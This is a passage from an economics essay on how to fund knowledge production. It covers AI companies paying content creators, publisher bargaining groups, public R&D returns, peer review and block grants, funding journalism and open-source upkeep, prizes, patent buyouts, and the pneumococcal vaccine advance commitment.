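The AI's quality is the same in both columns. Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data. The better one earns about two and a half times as much, and the weaker one about 15 times as much, though from a very small starting amount. Buyers lose, because they either pay more for human work or switch to an AI priced at its full value to them. Total welfare still rises, since the AI can match each buyer's taste exactly.

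Displacement in this model therefore does not harm creators' incomes. Any objection to it has to rest on something else, such as keeping human work affordable for buyers. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the money would sustain new work. Their model cannot be used to settle that because it holds the quality of each creator's work fixed.

The mechanism also requires a platform that sets the price of creators' work and would lose their data if they left. Google does not set newspaper subscription prices, and a company with permanent rights to an archive would lose less if the publisher left. The weaker creator wins back some buyers if getting a usable picture out of the AI takes enough effort. Something similar could still happen in news, because an AI company that pays a publisher directly has less need to send it visitors to keep it in business.

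### Bargaining as a group

If the ten health websites negotiated together, the AI company would have to agree or lose all ten, and the websites could ask for up to $1 million. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to be able to bargain collectively. Dai and colleagues propose a regulated intermediary that would bargain for creators and also correct the incentive to do too little.

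In the example of the original creator, the intermediary would charge the AI company $100 a unit and pass it on, so the creator would supply ten units. The company would then make nothing, so the intermediary would return a fixed sum to it out of the creator's earnings. If that sum is $250, the company makes the same profit as before, while the creator's gain after costs doubles from $125 to $250. Because the sum is fixed, it shares the benefit without reducing what the creator earns for each extra unit. But the intermediary can set these terms only if it knows how original each creator's work is and what it costs. Dai and colleagues assume that it has this information, but admit that getting it would be a central difficulty.

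The publishers' coalition SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) has the more modest aim of setting standards. It does not sell licences, and members still negotiate their own deals. The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded it in February 2026, and by October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to Stanciuc. Its first standard, launched that month, gives AI companies a way to record each time they retrieve, cite or display an article or use it in an answer, and to send those records to the publisher. If AI companies adopt it, the standard would help publishers who now negotiate without knowing how much they use their work, and it might let participants in Google's pilot check their payments.

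A group that set prices would run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on what they charge. Dai and colleagues think collective bargaining would probably need an exemption from antitrust law. US copyright law already provides such exemptions for several licensing schemes, including some for music.

There are good reasons to be wary of allowing producers to bargain as a group. If ten health websites publish versions of the same explanation, nine of them can achieve little without the tenth, because it could undercut them and still give the AI company everything it needs. A bargaining group therefore has to include nearly all the close substitutes, and such a group can overcharge. It might get most of $1 million for ten versions of an explanation when one would have been enough. A large AI company could afford that, but a start-up or a university might not, so the arrangement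 could protect the large company from competition.

Bargaining groups can also neglect producers who are not members or who have little influence within the group. SPUR's founders are large British news organisations, although press groups from Japan, Brazil, Argentina and Mexico have since joined. Brookings recommends rules that explicitly include local and independent media, alongside licensing schemes set by law. Wikipedia's editors would gain little from joining a bargaining group, because such a group's power comes from threatening to withdraw its members' work, and the editors have already licensed theirs to everyone.

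## What does government funding of knowledge achieve?

A government can pay for work that earns little from sales or bargaining, such as an encyclopedia article or a proof. It taxes people to fund the work, then lets everyone use the result for free. This ends free-riding, because nobody can lower their tax bill by claiming not to want the result. But because nobody buys the result, officials can't use sales to judge what each project is worth and have to estimate it.

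### What a tax dollar costs

Raising a dollar of tax costs the public more than a dollar. Suppose a plumber would do a job for $90 and a customer would pay up to $100 for it. If the government takes 20% of the plumber's income, the plumber has to charge $112.50 to keep $90, so the job doesn't happen. The two of them lose $10 of benefit, and the government collects nothing. In a 1985 study, Ballard, Shoven and Whalley put such losses in the United States at 17 to 56 cents for each extra dollar raised.

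The side-effects database has a fixed cost of $1 million and is worth $2 million if everyone can use it. Providing it free leaves the public $1 million better off, before counting the losses from taxation. A seller charging $2 could just cover the cost but would turn away half the potential users, leaving a net benefit of $0.5 million. Public funding is therefore better unless each dollar raised costs society more than $1.50.

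The limit depends on the fixed cost:

| Fixed cost | Who gets the database if a seller decides | Public funding is better if each dollar raised costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Half the potential users | $2.00 |
| $1 million | Half the potential users | $1.50 |
| $1.5 million | Nobody | $1.33 |
| $1.9 million | Nobody | $1.05 |

Public funding of a cheap database is worthwhile even if taxation is quite costly, because the tax bill is small and a paywall would turn away half the users. If the database costs $1.9 million, even a small cost of taxation could outweigh the net benefit, although no seller would build it. These figures assume that the government builds as cheaply as a seller and knows what the database is worth.

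### Measuring the return on public research

Governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, so some of the discoveries that follow might have happened without the money. Economists have tried several ways to account for this.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine an economy that skips research and development (R&D) for one year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's spending but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit of each dollar spent is then

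(g ÷ r) ÷ s

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the rate at which future benefits are discounted, and s is the share of national income spent on R&D. With American values of 1.8%, 5% and 2.7%, a dollar of R&D returns $13.30.

That figure is based on the assumptions that all growth comes from R&D and that the benefits arrive at once. If they take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only when firms also buy new equipment, and that investment is counted as a cost, the return falls to about $4. Including longer lives and better products, which are largely left out of GDP, raises the return again. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate.

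Their method assumes that R&D spending causes growth and does not test whether it does. If half of all growth would have happened without this spending, the return is half as large. The calculation also combines public and private R&D, so it cannot show whether the return on government research is above or below the average, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

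The funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, allow a better test of what funding causes. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute then funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so luck largely decides which get funded. Suppose ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall near the cutoff, and five would normally succeed. If seven do, the field receives extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is.

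*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used these windfalls to compare research areas and found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. It counted all patents in related areas, including those that did not cite NIH research, so the estimate allows for companies that cut their own research because the government was already doing it. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, much as Nelson would have expected. Patents are a crude measure of benefit, though, because many are worthless while some are very valuable, and a public finding that a treatment doesn't work may produce no patent.

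The most careful estimate for the economy as a whole comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They studied 257 large changes in the research budgets of five US agencies between 1947 and 2019, reading budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the NIH's share of the 2009 stimulus. Then they tracked business productivity for up to 15 years after the remaining changes, which included increases prompted by Sputnik and by Nixon's "war on cancer".

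Productivity did not change noticeably for several years after an increase in civilian research, then rose slowly. An increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. Military research had no clear effect within 15 years. This may be because much of it is secret and more of the money goes to developing particular products, or because its benefits take longer to appear.

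Part of the 0.2% came from roads, schools and universities that state and local governments built after the increases. Excluding these, a 1% larger stock of civilian research raises productivity by about 0.06%. That stock has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so adding a dollar to it raises output by roughly 0.06 ÷ 0.039, or $1.50, each year until the knowledge becomes obsolete. Fieldhouse and Mertens get between $1.40 and $2.10, depending on the method. They attribute about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to government research.

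One reason for caution is that most of the extra civilian money went to the space agency NASA, and the space race happened only once. Another is that Congress may fund a technology because a breakthrough is already expected. Fieldhouse and Mertens allow for this by including technology companies' share prices, which should reflect such news but could miss some of it. They also acknowledge that the margins of error in this kind of long-range estimate tend to be too narrow.

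The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the budget, used these results to estimate the economic effects of spending an extra $30 billion a year on civilian research from 2027 to 2036 (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*). In one calculation, it treated research as a stock of capital whose productivity gains build for 15 years and fade over the next 15. In another, it counted the extra researchers the money would employ and train. It also estimated that each federal dollar leads companies and state and local governments to spend 25 cents more on research, so public money adds to private research instead of replacing it.

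According to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026), each federal dollar spent on R&D adds $3.57 to GDP over 30 years, in present value, if the government borrows the money, and $3.82 if it raises taxes and cuts other spending. Both figures leave a good margin for the cost of taxation, but they are not wholly independent evidence, because the first calculation relies mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens for the size and timing of the gains.

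### Is the next dollar worth as much?

A legislature considering another billion dollars for research needs to know what that billion would achieve. Suppose an agency has funded three projects at $1 million each, and they turn out to be worth $20 million, $3 million and $1 million, an average of $8 million. If the agency chose the best projects first, a fourth $1 million project may be worth only $500,000, so funding it would be a mistake despite the high average. Extra money may also just raise salaries if there are no more trained researchers to hire.

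Jones and Summers reply that nobody can rank projects that well in advance. They cite a study of a venture capital firm whose partners' first scores barely predicted which start-ups would succeed. If funders can barely tell good projects from bad ones in advance, the next project they fund should be about as good as the average one.

They also calculate what happens if returns diminish. In their most pessimistic case, doubling research effort produces only 17% more innovation, and the next dollar returns $3.70 instead of $13.30, which still looks like a good return. But the same reduction would lower their conservative estimate of $5 to about $1.40, which is within the range of what raising a dollar of tax costs the economy. The case for more spending is therefore strong, but weaker than the averages suggest.

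The extra patents that Azoulay and colleagues found came from grants near the NIH cutoff, which a slightly smaller budget would eliminate. In 2025, Azoulay, Clancy and two co-authors considered a much larger cut. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40% of NIH funding from 1980 to 2007. They looked for connections between this funding and 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, a sample described in Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025). More than half of the drugs had such a connection, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

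A connection can be as slight as a patent that cites a paper, so this doesn't mean that half of the drugs would not exist without the grants. Another laboratory might have made the same finding, or the company might not have needed it. But these connections are hard to reconcile with the idea that the lowest-ranked grants are mostly waste.

### What governments spend

The US government spent $179 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2024, about half of it on defence. The NIH accounted for $45 billion of the $89 billion in civilian spending, followed by NASA with $11 billion, the Department of Energy with $10 billion and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with $7 billion.

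Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) report in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that federal R&D spending has fallen from more than 1.8% of GDP in the mid-1960s to 0.75%. They think research is easy to cut because its benefits are slow and hard to see, and because cutting grants angers fewer voters than cutting pensions or health care. In recent rounds of deficit reduction, though, Congress mostly cut military research and spared or increased civilian research.

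For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed deep cuts to civilian research. It wanted to reduce the NIH budget from roughly $48 billion to about $27 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), and to give the NSF $3.9 billion. Congress instead enacted a budget in early 2026 that gave the NIH about $48.7 billion and the NSF $8.75 billion.

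American University's *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding* estimates that a 25% cut in public R&D would cause long-run damage comparable to the fall in GDP during the Great Recession. The estimate comes from a model, but it is fairly close to what Fieldhouse and Mertens' results imply. By their estimates, productivity would fall by about 3% if the government's whole stock of R&D shrank by a quarter. That figure assumes military research is as useful as civilian research, and they found no good evidence that it is.

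The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for 2028 to 2034, which national governments and the European Parliament must approve. National governments pay for most public research in Europe from their own budgets.

### Who should choose the projects?

From 2010 to 2023, universities received 37% of American agencies' civilian research money, the agencies' own laboratories 27%, businesses 15%, and research centres that outside organizations run for the government 11%. Most of the rest went to nonprofits.

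Universities usually compete for this money through peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal. Reviewers can recognise good work to some extent. In a 2015 study of more than 130,000 NIH grants, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even among applicants with similar records. But reviewers struggle to choose between strong proposals. In a 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers scored 25 NIH applications, and their scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different ones. Some funders, including the British Academy, now draw lots among proposals that pass an initial review. That seems sensible if a long meeting would produce a nearly random result anyway.

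Peer review can also be unfair. Donna Ginther and colleagues found in 2011 that Black applicants were 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win an NIH grant, after allowing for education, publications and earlier awards. Later research traced part of the gap to the topics applicants chose, which leaves open whether reviewers undervalued those topics.

Applying for grants takes a lot of time. Australian researchers spent an estimated 550 working years preparing proposals for one round of medical funding in 2012, and about four in five proposals failed. Money also moves slowly after a legislature approves it. Campbell and colleagues found that the NSF typically spends less than 20% of its basic research money in the year Congress provides it, and takes about seven years to spend it all.

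A block grant avoids most of this by giving a university a lump sum to spend on research as it sees fit. A mathematician with an odd idea can start on it without persuading a national committee. British universities receive about £2 billion a year in block grants, based mostly on an assessment of their past research every several years. The 2021 assessment cost about £471 million, a few percent of the money it would be used to allocate. But because the money depends on past success, a new institution may struggle to get any, and a complacent one can keep receiving it for years because of earlier work.

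Government laboratories suit work that has to continue for decades, such as keeping weather records or maintaining measurement standards. They would suit the side-effects database, which needs permanent staff more than a new proposal every three years. But a minister can give orders to a government laboratory more easily than to a university.

There is little direct evidence on which funding method produces the most knowledge. In a 2011 comparison, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that biologists with long, flexible funding from the private Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced more highly cited papers than similar NIH-funded scientists, and also more flops. The institute picks its scientists carefully, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of its funding methods. The findings still suggest that some public money should go to people instead of projects. Governments can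 also pay for results through prizes, but they still have to decide which results to reward.

Vouchers let citizens, rather than officials or experts, decide what to fund. Each citizen receives a sum of public money that they can only pass on to a project or organization. In Italy's version, taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a charity, university or research body. The largest recipient is AIRC, a cancer research foundation, which gets roughly €70 million a year.

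A voucher prevents free-riding on payment, because people can't keep the money, but they can still leave the work of choosing well to others. One voucher hardly affects the outcome, so few people will compare proposals in plant genetics. Vouchers will probably favour familiar causes and organizations with large advertising budgets. They make more sense for local news, which readers can judge for themselves, than for basic research.

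### Can a government pay its own critics?

Public funding is riskier for journalism, because a newspaper's most valuable work may embarrass the people who approve its budget. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli studied four Argentine newspapers from 1998 to 2007, when the government could choose where to place its advertising. In months when a newspaper received more money from this advertising, it gave less front-page space to government corruption scandals. This is a concern whether officials were buying silence or rewarding newspapers that were already friendly.

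The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a National Journalism Foundation that would borrow methods from science funding, including peer review. She points out that scientists also had to work out how to accept government money while staying independent. Other funders have interests too. Hedge funds own half of American newspapers, and money from technology platforms could make newspapers dependent on companies they ought to investigate.

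Peer review offers less protection than this comparison suggests. By May 2025 the Trump administration had terminated more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to ITIF. If a government can cancel funding for medical research that has passed review, it can also cancel funding for an investigation of a minister.

Bloch-Wehba also warns against relying on a yearly legislative vote and suggests that a dedicated tax might be safer. Congress used to approve money two years in advance for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported American public radio and television. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation dissolved itself in January 2026. Congress could also repeal a dedicated tax, though it would have to do so openly.

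Government funding is safest when officials have the least to decide. Norway, for example, has long subsidised newspapers largely by formula, using measures such as circulation. This makes it hard for an official who dislikes a story to punish the newspaper that printed it. But a formula based on circulation funds gossip as readily as investigations, so some of the money will be wasted. That waste is probably worth accepting for journalism, because political control would do more harm than some bad spending.

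### Paying for upkeep

Funders often neglect knowledge that already exists. David lists poor documentation of public databases as a persistent failing of open science, and researchers who are rewarded for being first have little reason to improve it. A new database might have had a better chance of winning a grant than the Arabidopsis Information Resource, a plant genetics database used by biologists worldwide, which lost its NSF funding in 2013 and turned to subscriptions.

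In 2022, Germany created the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, to support open-source software that many other programs depend on. In its first few years, the fund put roughly €24 million into about 60 projects, including curl. It mostly pays for agreed tasks, such as fixing security weaknesses or writing tests, so officials can check that the work was done. This approach works better for a backlog of repairs than for the daily work of answering bug reports, which is hard to specify in a contract. The agency has also started to pay some maintainers directly.

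The sums are tiny compared with the billions that organizations contribute to open source each year. But companies mostly maintain the software they use themselves, while a public agency can look for a neglected package that thousands of companies rely on. A 2025 study by OpenForum Europe proposed a similar fund of at least €350 million for the whole European Union.

The benefit of such funds is hard to measure because good maintenance prevents failures, and prevented failures are hard to count. The number of projects supported is a poor measure of that benefit. An agency could learn more by comparing projects that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it, as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants.

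### Knowledge that crosses borders

Germany helps pay for curl, which people all over the world use. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will turn down some projects that are worth far more than they cost.

*The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) used the same changes in American research budgets to estimate the effect on productivity in 69 other countries from 1980 to 2019. An increase equal to 1% of the federal R&D stock raised foreign productivity by about 1% after 12 years. The effect peaked at 1.8% in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at 0.7% in OECD members other than the United States. Poorer countries may gain more because they import much of their machinery, or because they can adopt a new technology without scrapping an old one, as when they skipped landlines and adopted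 mobile phones.

De Souza and colleagues calculate that the United States captures at most about half of the productivity gains from its civilian research. They tried to account for worldwide technological trends that could affect both American budgets and foreign productivity, but the exact figure remains uncertain. They found no sign that other countries cut their own research in response. Foreign companies and universities did slightly more research, though the data did not cover the countries that gained the most.

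The law blog Written Description distinguishes three situations, which the $1.5 million database can illustrate. If four countries would each gain $500,000 from it, none will build it alone, although together they would gain $2 million. If one country would gain $1.6 million, it has reason to build the database and let the others use it. If two would each gain $1.6 million, either could profitably pay, but each may wait for the other to do so. Agreeing on which of them pays should be easier than persuading countries to fund a database that none would profit from building alone.

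Countries also fund research for reasons that don't depend on who uses the results, such as attracting scientists and companies, supporting their own industries, or winning prestige. International agreements on patents and copyright add to the incentive, because they let a country earn money abroad when its companies turn public research into products. These motives favour work that leads to products or headlines. They give countries less reason to fund a database of side effects in cheap, old drugs, even if doctors everywhere would use it.

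Free-riding between countries probably does not explain most of the underfunding in the United States. If Fieldhouse and Mertens are right, Americans would gain from more civilian research even without counting the benefits to other countries. A better explanation seems to be that results usually come after the politicians who approved the money have left office. Free-riding matters more for smaller countries, which keep less of the benefit. European governments overcame it in particle physics by founding the laboratory CERN, whose members pay roughly in proportion to national income. That works partly because a particle accelerator is too expensive for most countries to build alone. With a database that any one of them could afford, each country has more reason to wait for another to pay.

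## Should funders pay before the work or for its results?

Governments usually pay for research before anyone knows how it will turn out, but a funder can also wait and pay only for work that succeeds. A prize rewards whoever reaches a stated goal. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product on set terms if somebody supplies it. A patent buyout pays an inventor to let everyone use an existing invention. Retroactive funding pays for work after people have seen how useful it is, often without a goal set beforehand.

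Paying for results spares the funder the cost of failed attempts. But somebody still has to bear that cost, and somebody has to pay for the work in the meantime:

| Method | Who pays for failures | Who judges the value, and when | Does the producer need money first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | Funder, before the work | No |
| Prize | Producer | Funder, before the work | Yes |
| Advance purchase commitment | Producer | Funder beforehand, then buyers | Yes |
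| Patent buyout | Producer | Rival companies, after the invention | Yes |
| Retroactive funding | Producer | Funder or voters, after people use it | Yes |

### A project that will probably fail

Suppose a laboratory has an idea for a blood test that would show which patients a drug will harm. Trying it costs $300,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. A working test would be worth $5 million to the public, so the attempt has an expected value of $500,000 and is worth making.

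If a prize of P is the laboratory's only reward, it breaks even on average when

0.1 × P = $300,000

The prize therefore has to be at least $3 million. A smaller one would not have justified the risk, even though a winner who spent $300,000 may look overpaid. Grants would cost as much, because a funder would spend an average of $3 million on attempts like this one for each success.

A laboratory without savings still cannot start. It needs $300,000 now, and nine times out of ten it will have nothing to repay a lender with. An investor might put up the money in return for the prize. But if the prize arrives after three years and the investor wants a 10% annual return, the prize has to be about $4 million. If the investor cannot judge the science and puts the chance of success at one in twenty, the prize has to be about $8 million, which is more than the test is worth. Even a laboratory that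 could afford ten independent attempts would have a 35% chance of failing at all of them.

Prizes therefore favour people with rich backers. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for flying a person to the edge of space twice within two weeks. The team that won it in 2004 had received more than $20 million from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft.

A funder can also combine the two methods. If it gives the laboratory a $200,000 grant and offers a $1 million prize, it still spends an average of $300,000 per attempt, but the laboratory has to find only $100,000. The laboratory also has a reason to be honest about its chances, because it would lose money on average if they were really one in twenty.

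Ordinary grants already reward results to some extent. The National Institutes of Health does not ask for its money back when a project fails, but a researcher with nothing to show for one grant will struggle to get the next. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, argue that such grants operate much like prizes. Tying new grants to past results helps established researchers more than newcomers, who have no earlier success to point to.

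### Who knows what the work is worth?

Grants rely heavily on the funder's judgement of which laboratories are likely to succeed. If it backs laboratories with a one in twenty chance of success, each working blood test costs it $6 million on average. A $3 million prize would deter those laboratories, provided they know their own odds. But to offer the prize, the funder has to know roughly what the test would be worth and describe it precisely enough to tell whether an entry qualifies.

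In 1983 the economist Brian Wright published the first formal analysis of how to choose between patents, prizes and research contracts when funders and inventors know different things. *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 2001) reports that he found rewards better than patents if the government's information is good enough. Gallini and Scotchmer, who follow his approach, start with the case where everyone knows what each project would cost and be worth. The funder should then choose the best projects and pay on delivery.

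Patents have an advantage when only companies know an invention's likely value, because each company risks its own money on its judgement. If the funder knows the value, as an army may when it orders a weapon, a prize can motivate inventors just as well without letting them charge monopoly prices. In *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, Hemel and Ouellette (2013) suggest grants when the funder is good at evaluating proposals, and tax credits when innovators know more about their projects than the government does but struggle to raise outside money.

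Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, add that funders should share more of the risk when research is riskier, by covering costs in advance or committing to pay. By these standards, a prize suits the blood test, because its purpose is clear even though nobody knows how to make it. A grant suits a mathematician exploring an odd idea, because nobody could write prize rules for a result they can't predict. Copyright suits a computer game, because players can judge its quality better than officials can.

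A prize can also be too large. Suppose the funder offers the full $5 million for the blood test, and any number of laboratories can try at the same time, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. If several succeed, one wins at random. Up to 11 laboratories can enter and still expect to profit. Together, 11 laboratories would spend $3.3 million for a 69% chance of a working test, so the expected gain to society is only about $130,000. A $3.5 million prize would attract four laboratories and produce an expected gain of about $520,000.

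Funders may also choose the wrong goal. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have typically targeted demonstrations rather than products that people could use at scale. For example, Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a method that improved its film recommendations by 10%, but never used the full winning system because of the engineering work required.

A prize also does not automatically make the result free. Brennan and colleagues list the terms of 21 prizes. Four required winners to hand over their intellectual property, and 14 required only a licence. A funder that wants everyone to benefit has to write that into the prize's rules.

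### Letting inventors choose a reward

Shavell and van Ypersele compare exclusive rights, such as patents and copyright, with a system in which the government pays the inventor and everyone can use the invention immediately. In their model, the inventor knows how much demand there will be, while the government knows only the range of possibilities.

Suppose a developer could build either a small database worth $1 million or a large one worth $3 million, and the government cannot tell which it will be. As before, a seller can collect half of the total value, and the price shuts out users who would have received another quarter of it. With exclusive rights, the small database earns $500,000 and the large one $1.5 million, so the developer has too little reason to build either.

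If the government instead pays $2 million, the average value, for any database, everyone can use it. But the developer might now spend $1.8 million on the small database, which is worth only $1 million, or decline to spend $2.5 million on the large one, which is worth more than that. Shavell and van Ypersele show that either exclusive rights or rewards can be the better system.

Their more useful result is that exclusive rights do worse than a system in which inventors can choose between those rights and a government payment. Suppose the government offers slightly more than $500,000 to anyone who gives up the right to charge. The owner of the small database accepts. The incentive to build it has hardly changed, but users who would not have bought access now get $250,000 of benefit. The owner of the large database refuses and keeps selling access.

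This proof leaves out the cost of taxation, as Shavell and van Ypersele acknowledge. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 20 cents, funding the $500,000 reward causes a loss of $100,000, which is still less than the gain. If the extra cost is more than 50 cents per dollar, the reward does more harm than good.

Keeping a choice also protects inventors from being underpaid by the government. In 1802 Eli Whitney sold South Carolina the rights to his cotton gin for $50,000. A year later the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had him arrested, though the legislature reversed the decision in 1804. Roin (2014), in *Intellectual Property versus Prizes*, argues that exclusive rights may be better than prizes even when the government can work out the right reward, because they keep protecting inventors from underpayment.

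### Using an auction to set the price

Governments have occasionally bought patents so that anyone could use the inventions. In 1839 France granted Louis Daguerre 6,000 francs a year for his method of photography and his partner 4,000 a year, then released the method to the public everywhere except England. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages. But officials who can set any price may pay too little, or pay too much to companies that lobby them.

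Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed asking an inventor's rivals what the patent is worth. The scheme works as follows:

1. An inventor who wants to sell asks the government to hold an auction.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids. Suppose the highest three are $110 million, $100 million and $90 million.
3. The government offers the inventor a multiple of the third-highest bid. If it doubles the bid, the offer is $180 million.
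4. The inventor can refuse and keep the patent.
5. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. Nine times out of ten, say, it lets everyone use the invention. Otherwise it sells the patent to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, in this case $100 million.

The occasional sales give companies a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government never sold a patent, companies could bid anything without consequence. With a one-in-ten chance of a sale, a company may have to buy at a loss if it bids too much or may miss a bargain if it bids too little.

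Kremer includes the markup because a patent is worth less to its owner than the invention is worth to the public. He estimated that new drugs are worth 2.7 times what a seller charging a single price could earn from them. This estimate assumes that people's willingness to pay for drugs is proportional to their income, which he calls a "crude assumption". He used the estimate and studies of the returns to research to propose a markup of at least two.

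The markup also helps when the owner knows more than the bidders about what the patent will earn, which can otherwise prevent a sale. In Kremer's example, bidders know only that the patent's value is equally likely to be anywhere within a certain range. If the government doubles the bids, bidders can safely offer the average of that range, because twice the average is enough to persuade the owner to sell even if the patent has the highest possible value.

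Collusion is the main weakness. Suppose the inventor bribes three companies to bid $300 million each. The government then offers $600 million instead of $180 million, so the inventor gains $420 million. The company that wins the auction has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $300 million for a patent worth $110 million, an average loss of $19 million, which the inventor can easily cover. Selling more of the patents would not alone stop this, because each dollar added to all three bids brings the inventor two dollars and costs the winning company at most one.

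Kremer therefore tries to make bribery hard to arrange and easy to detect. He would base the payment on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three companies, reward whistle-blowers, and forbid inventors to buy their patents back. If officials suspected a bidder, they could cancel the lottery and make the bidder buy the patent at its own inflated price. They could also cap the payment at a multiple of the drug's past sales, though companies might then inflate their sales. Kremer admits that these measures would not eliminate collusion.

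Another difficulty is that the government can overpay for inventions that work together. Suppose two patents are worth $10 million each alone and $100 million together. Once everyone can use one of them, the other is worth $90 million. If the government buys them separately at double their value, it may pay $180 million for each, or $360 million for a pair worth $200 million to the public. Kremer would have the government refuse to buy such patents separately.

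He thought the scheme suited drugs best, because many firms can manufacture them and bidders can learn a lot about them from safety trials. He suggested that a foundation try it first. No company would bid for a theorem, since nobody can own one. But a prize can reward a theorem, because mathematicians can check the proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, although Grigori Perelman, who solved one of them, turned the money down.

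### Paying for estimated value

In *Could we make information free?*, Christiano (2016) proposed a more general system in which the government would estimate what a product is worth to society and reimburse its producer, who would then sell it at or below marginal cost. The side-effects database would therefore be free to use. If the government paid the full $2 million the database is worth, a developer would build it as long as the fixed cost was below that amount, and all million potential users could consult it.

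Producers might overstate the marginal cost. If the owner claimed that serving each user cost 50 cents, one user in eight would stay away, and the owner would collect $437,500 from the rest on top of the reimbursement. Christiano's scheme includes penalties for breaking the rules and incentives for producers to take part. Auditors could check a server bill fairly easily, but would find it harder to tell whether an expert's time went into serving users or producing new material.

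Producers also have a reason to exaggerate how much people use their work. Shavell and van Ypersele give the example of an inventor who is paid more for each pill sold than the pill costs to make, and so buys pills from the manufacturer. Faking use of a free database is even easier. At $2 a user, the database's owner could earn $1 million at almost no cost by running a program that imitates 500,000 users. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* presents a model in which sales can still guide the price of a patent even though the inventor can manipulate them, but sales provide very little information about real demand if faking it costs nothing.

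Even genuine sales can overstate the value of a contribution. Kremer imagines General Motors attaching a useless piece of metal to a Chevrolet and claiming a reward because the car sells well. An encyclopedia publisher could similarly add a worthless appendix and claim that every reader had used it.

Honest mistakes in the estimates may do less damage. Suppose officials are equally likely to value the $2 million database at $1 million or $3 million, and the developer learns their estimate only after building it. The developer expects to be paid $2 million on average, which is the right incentive, although a small developer might go bankrupt after a low estimate. Mistakes that producers can predict are worse. If officials habitually overlook the value of negative results, scientists will publish few of them, and if officials overrate attractive charts, producers will make too many.

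Paying the full value can also be expensive. If the database costs only $500,000 to build, a $2 million payment leaves the developer with a large profit at taxpayers' expense. Taxation costs an extra 20 cents per dollar, so the net benefit is $1.1 million, barely more than the $1 million from leaving the database to a seller. A grant that covered only the fixed cost would yield a net benefit of $1.4 million, but officials would have to choose the project in advance and know what it should cost. Christiano's proposal therefore makes most sense where officials cannot tell beforehand which projects are promising but can measure their use fairly reliably afterwards.

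### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known test of paying for results is an advance commitment for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to create a market for a vaccine suited to poor countries. Companies that agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose would receive a share of the subsidy, which raised their revenue to $7 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses.

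The commitment addressed a problem that can deter companies from developing vaccines. Once a vaccine exists, a large buyer can bargain the price down towards the cost of making another dose, leaving nothing to pay for the research and the factory. The donors signed binding contracts that prevented them from doing this. They also paid only for doses that countries ordered, so companies could not earn the money with a product nobody wanted.

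In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. The Serum Institute of India later joined at a lower price, about $2 a dose. More than 150 million children received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to a 2020 review by Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder that *Prizes vs Patents* summarises.

It is much less clear how many of those lives the commitment saved. The subsidy cost about $2,100 per life saved if all of those children would have died without the commitment, but $21,000 if the vaccine would have saved nine in ten of them anyway. Neither figure includes the part of the doses' price that the subsidy didn't cover. Kremer and his co-authors acknowledge that they do not know when vaccines would have arrived without the commitment, or at what price.

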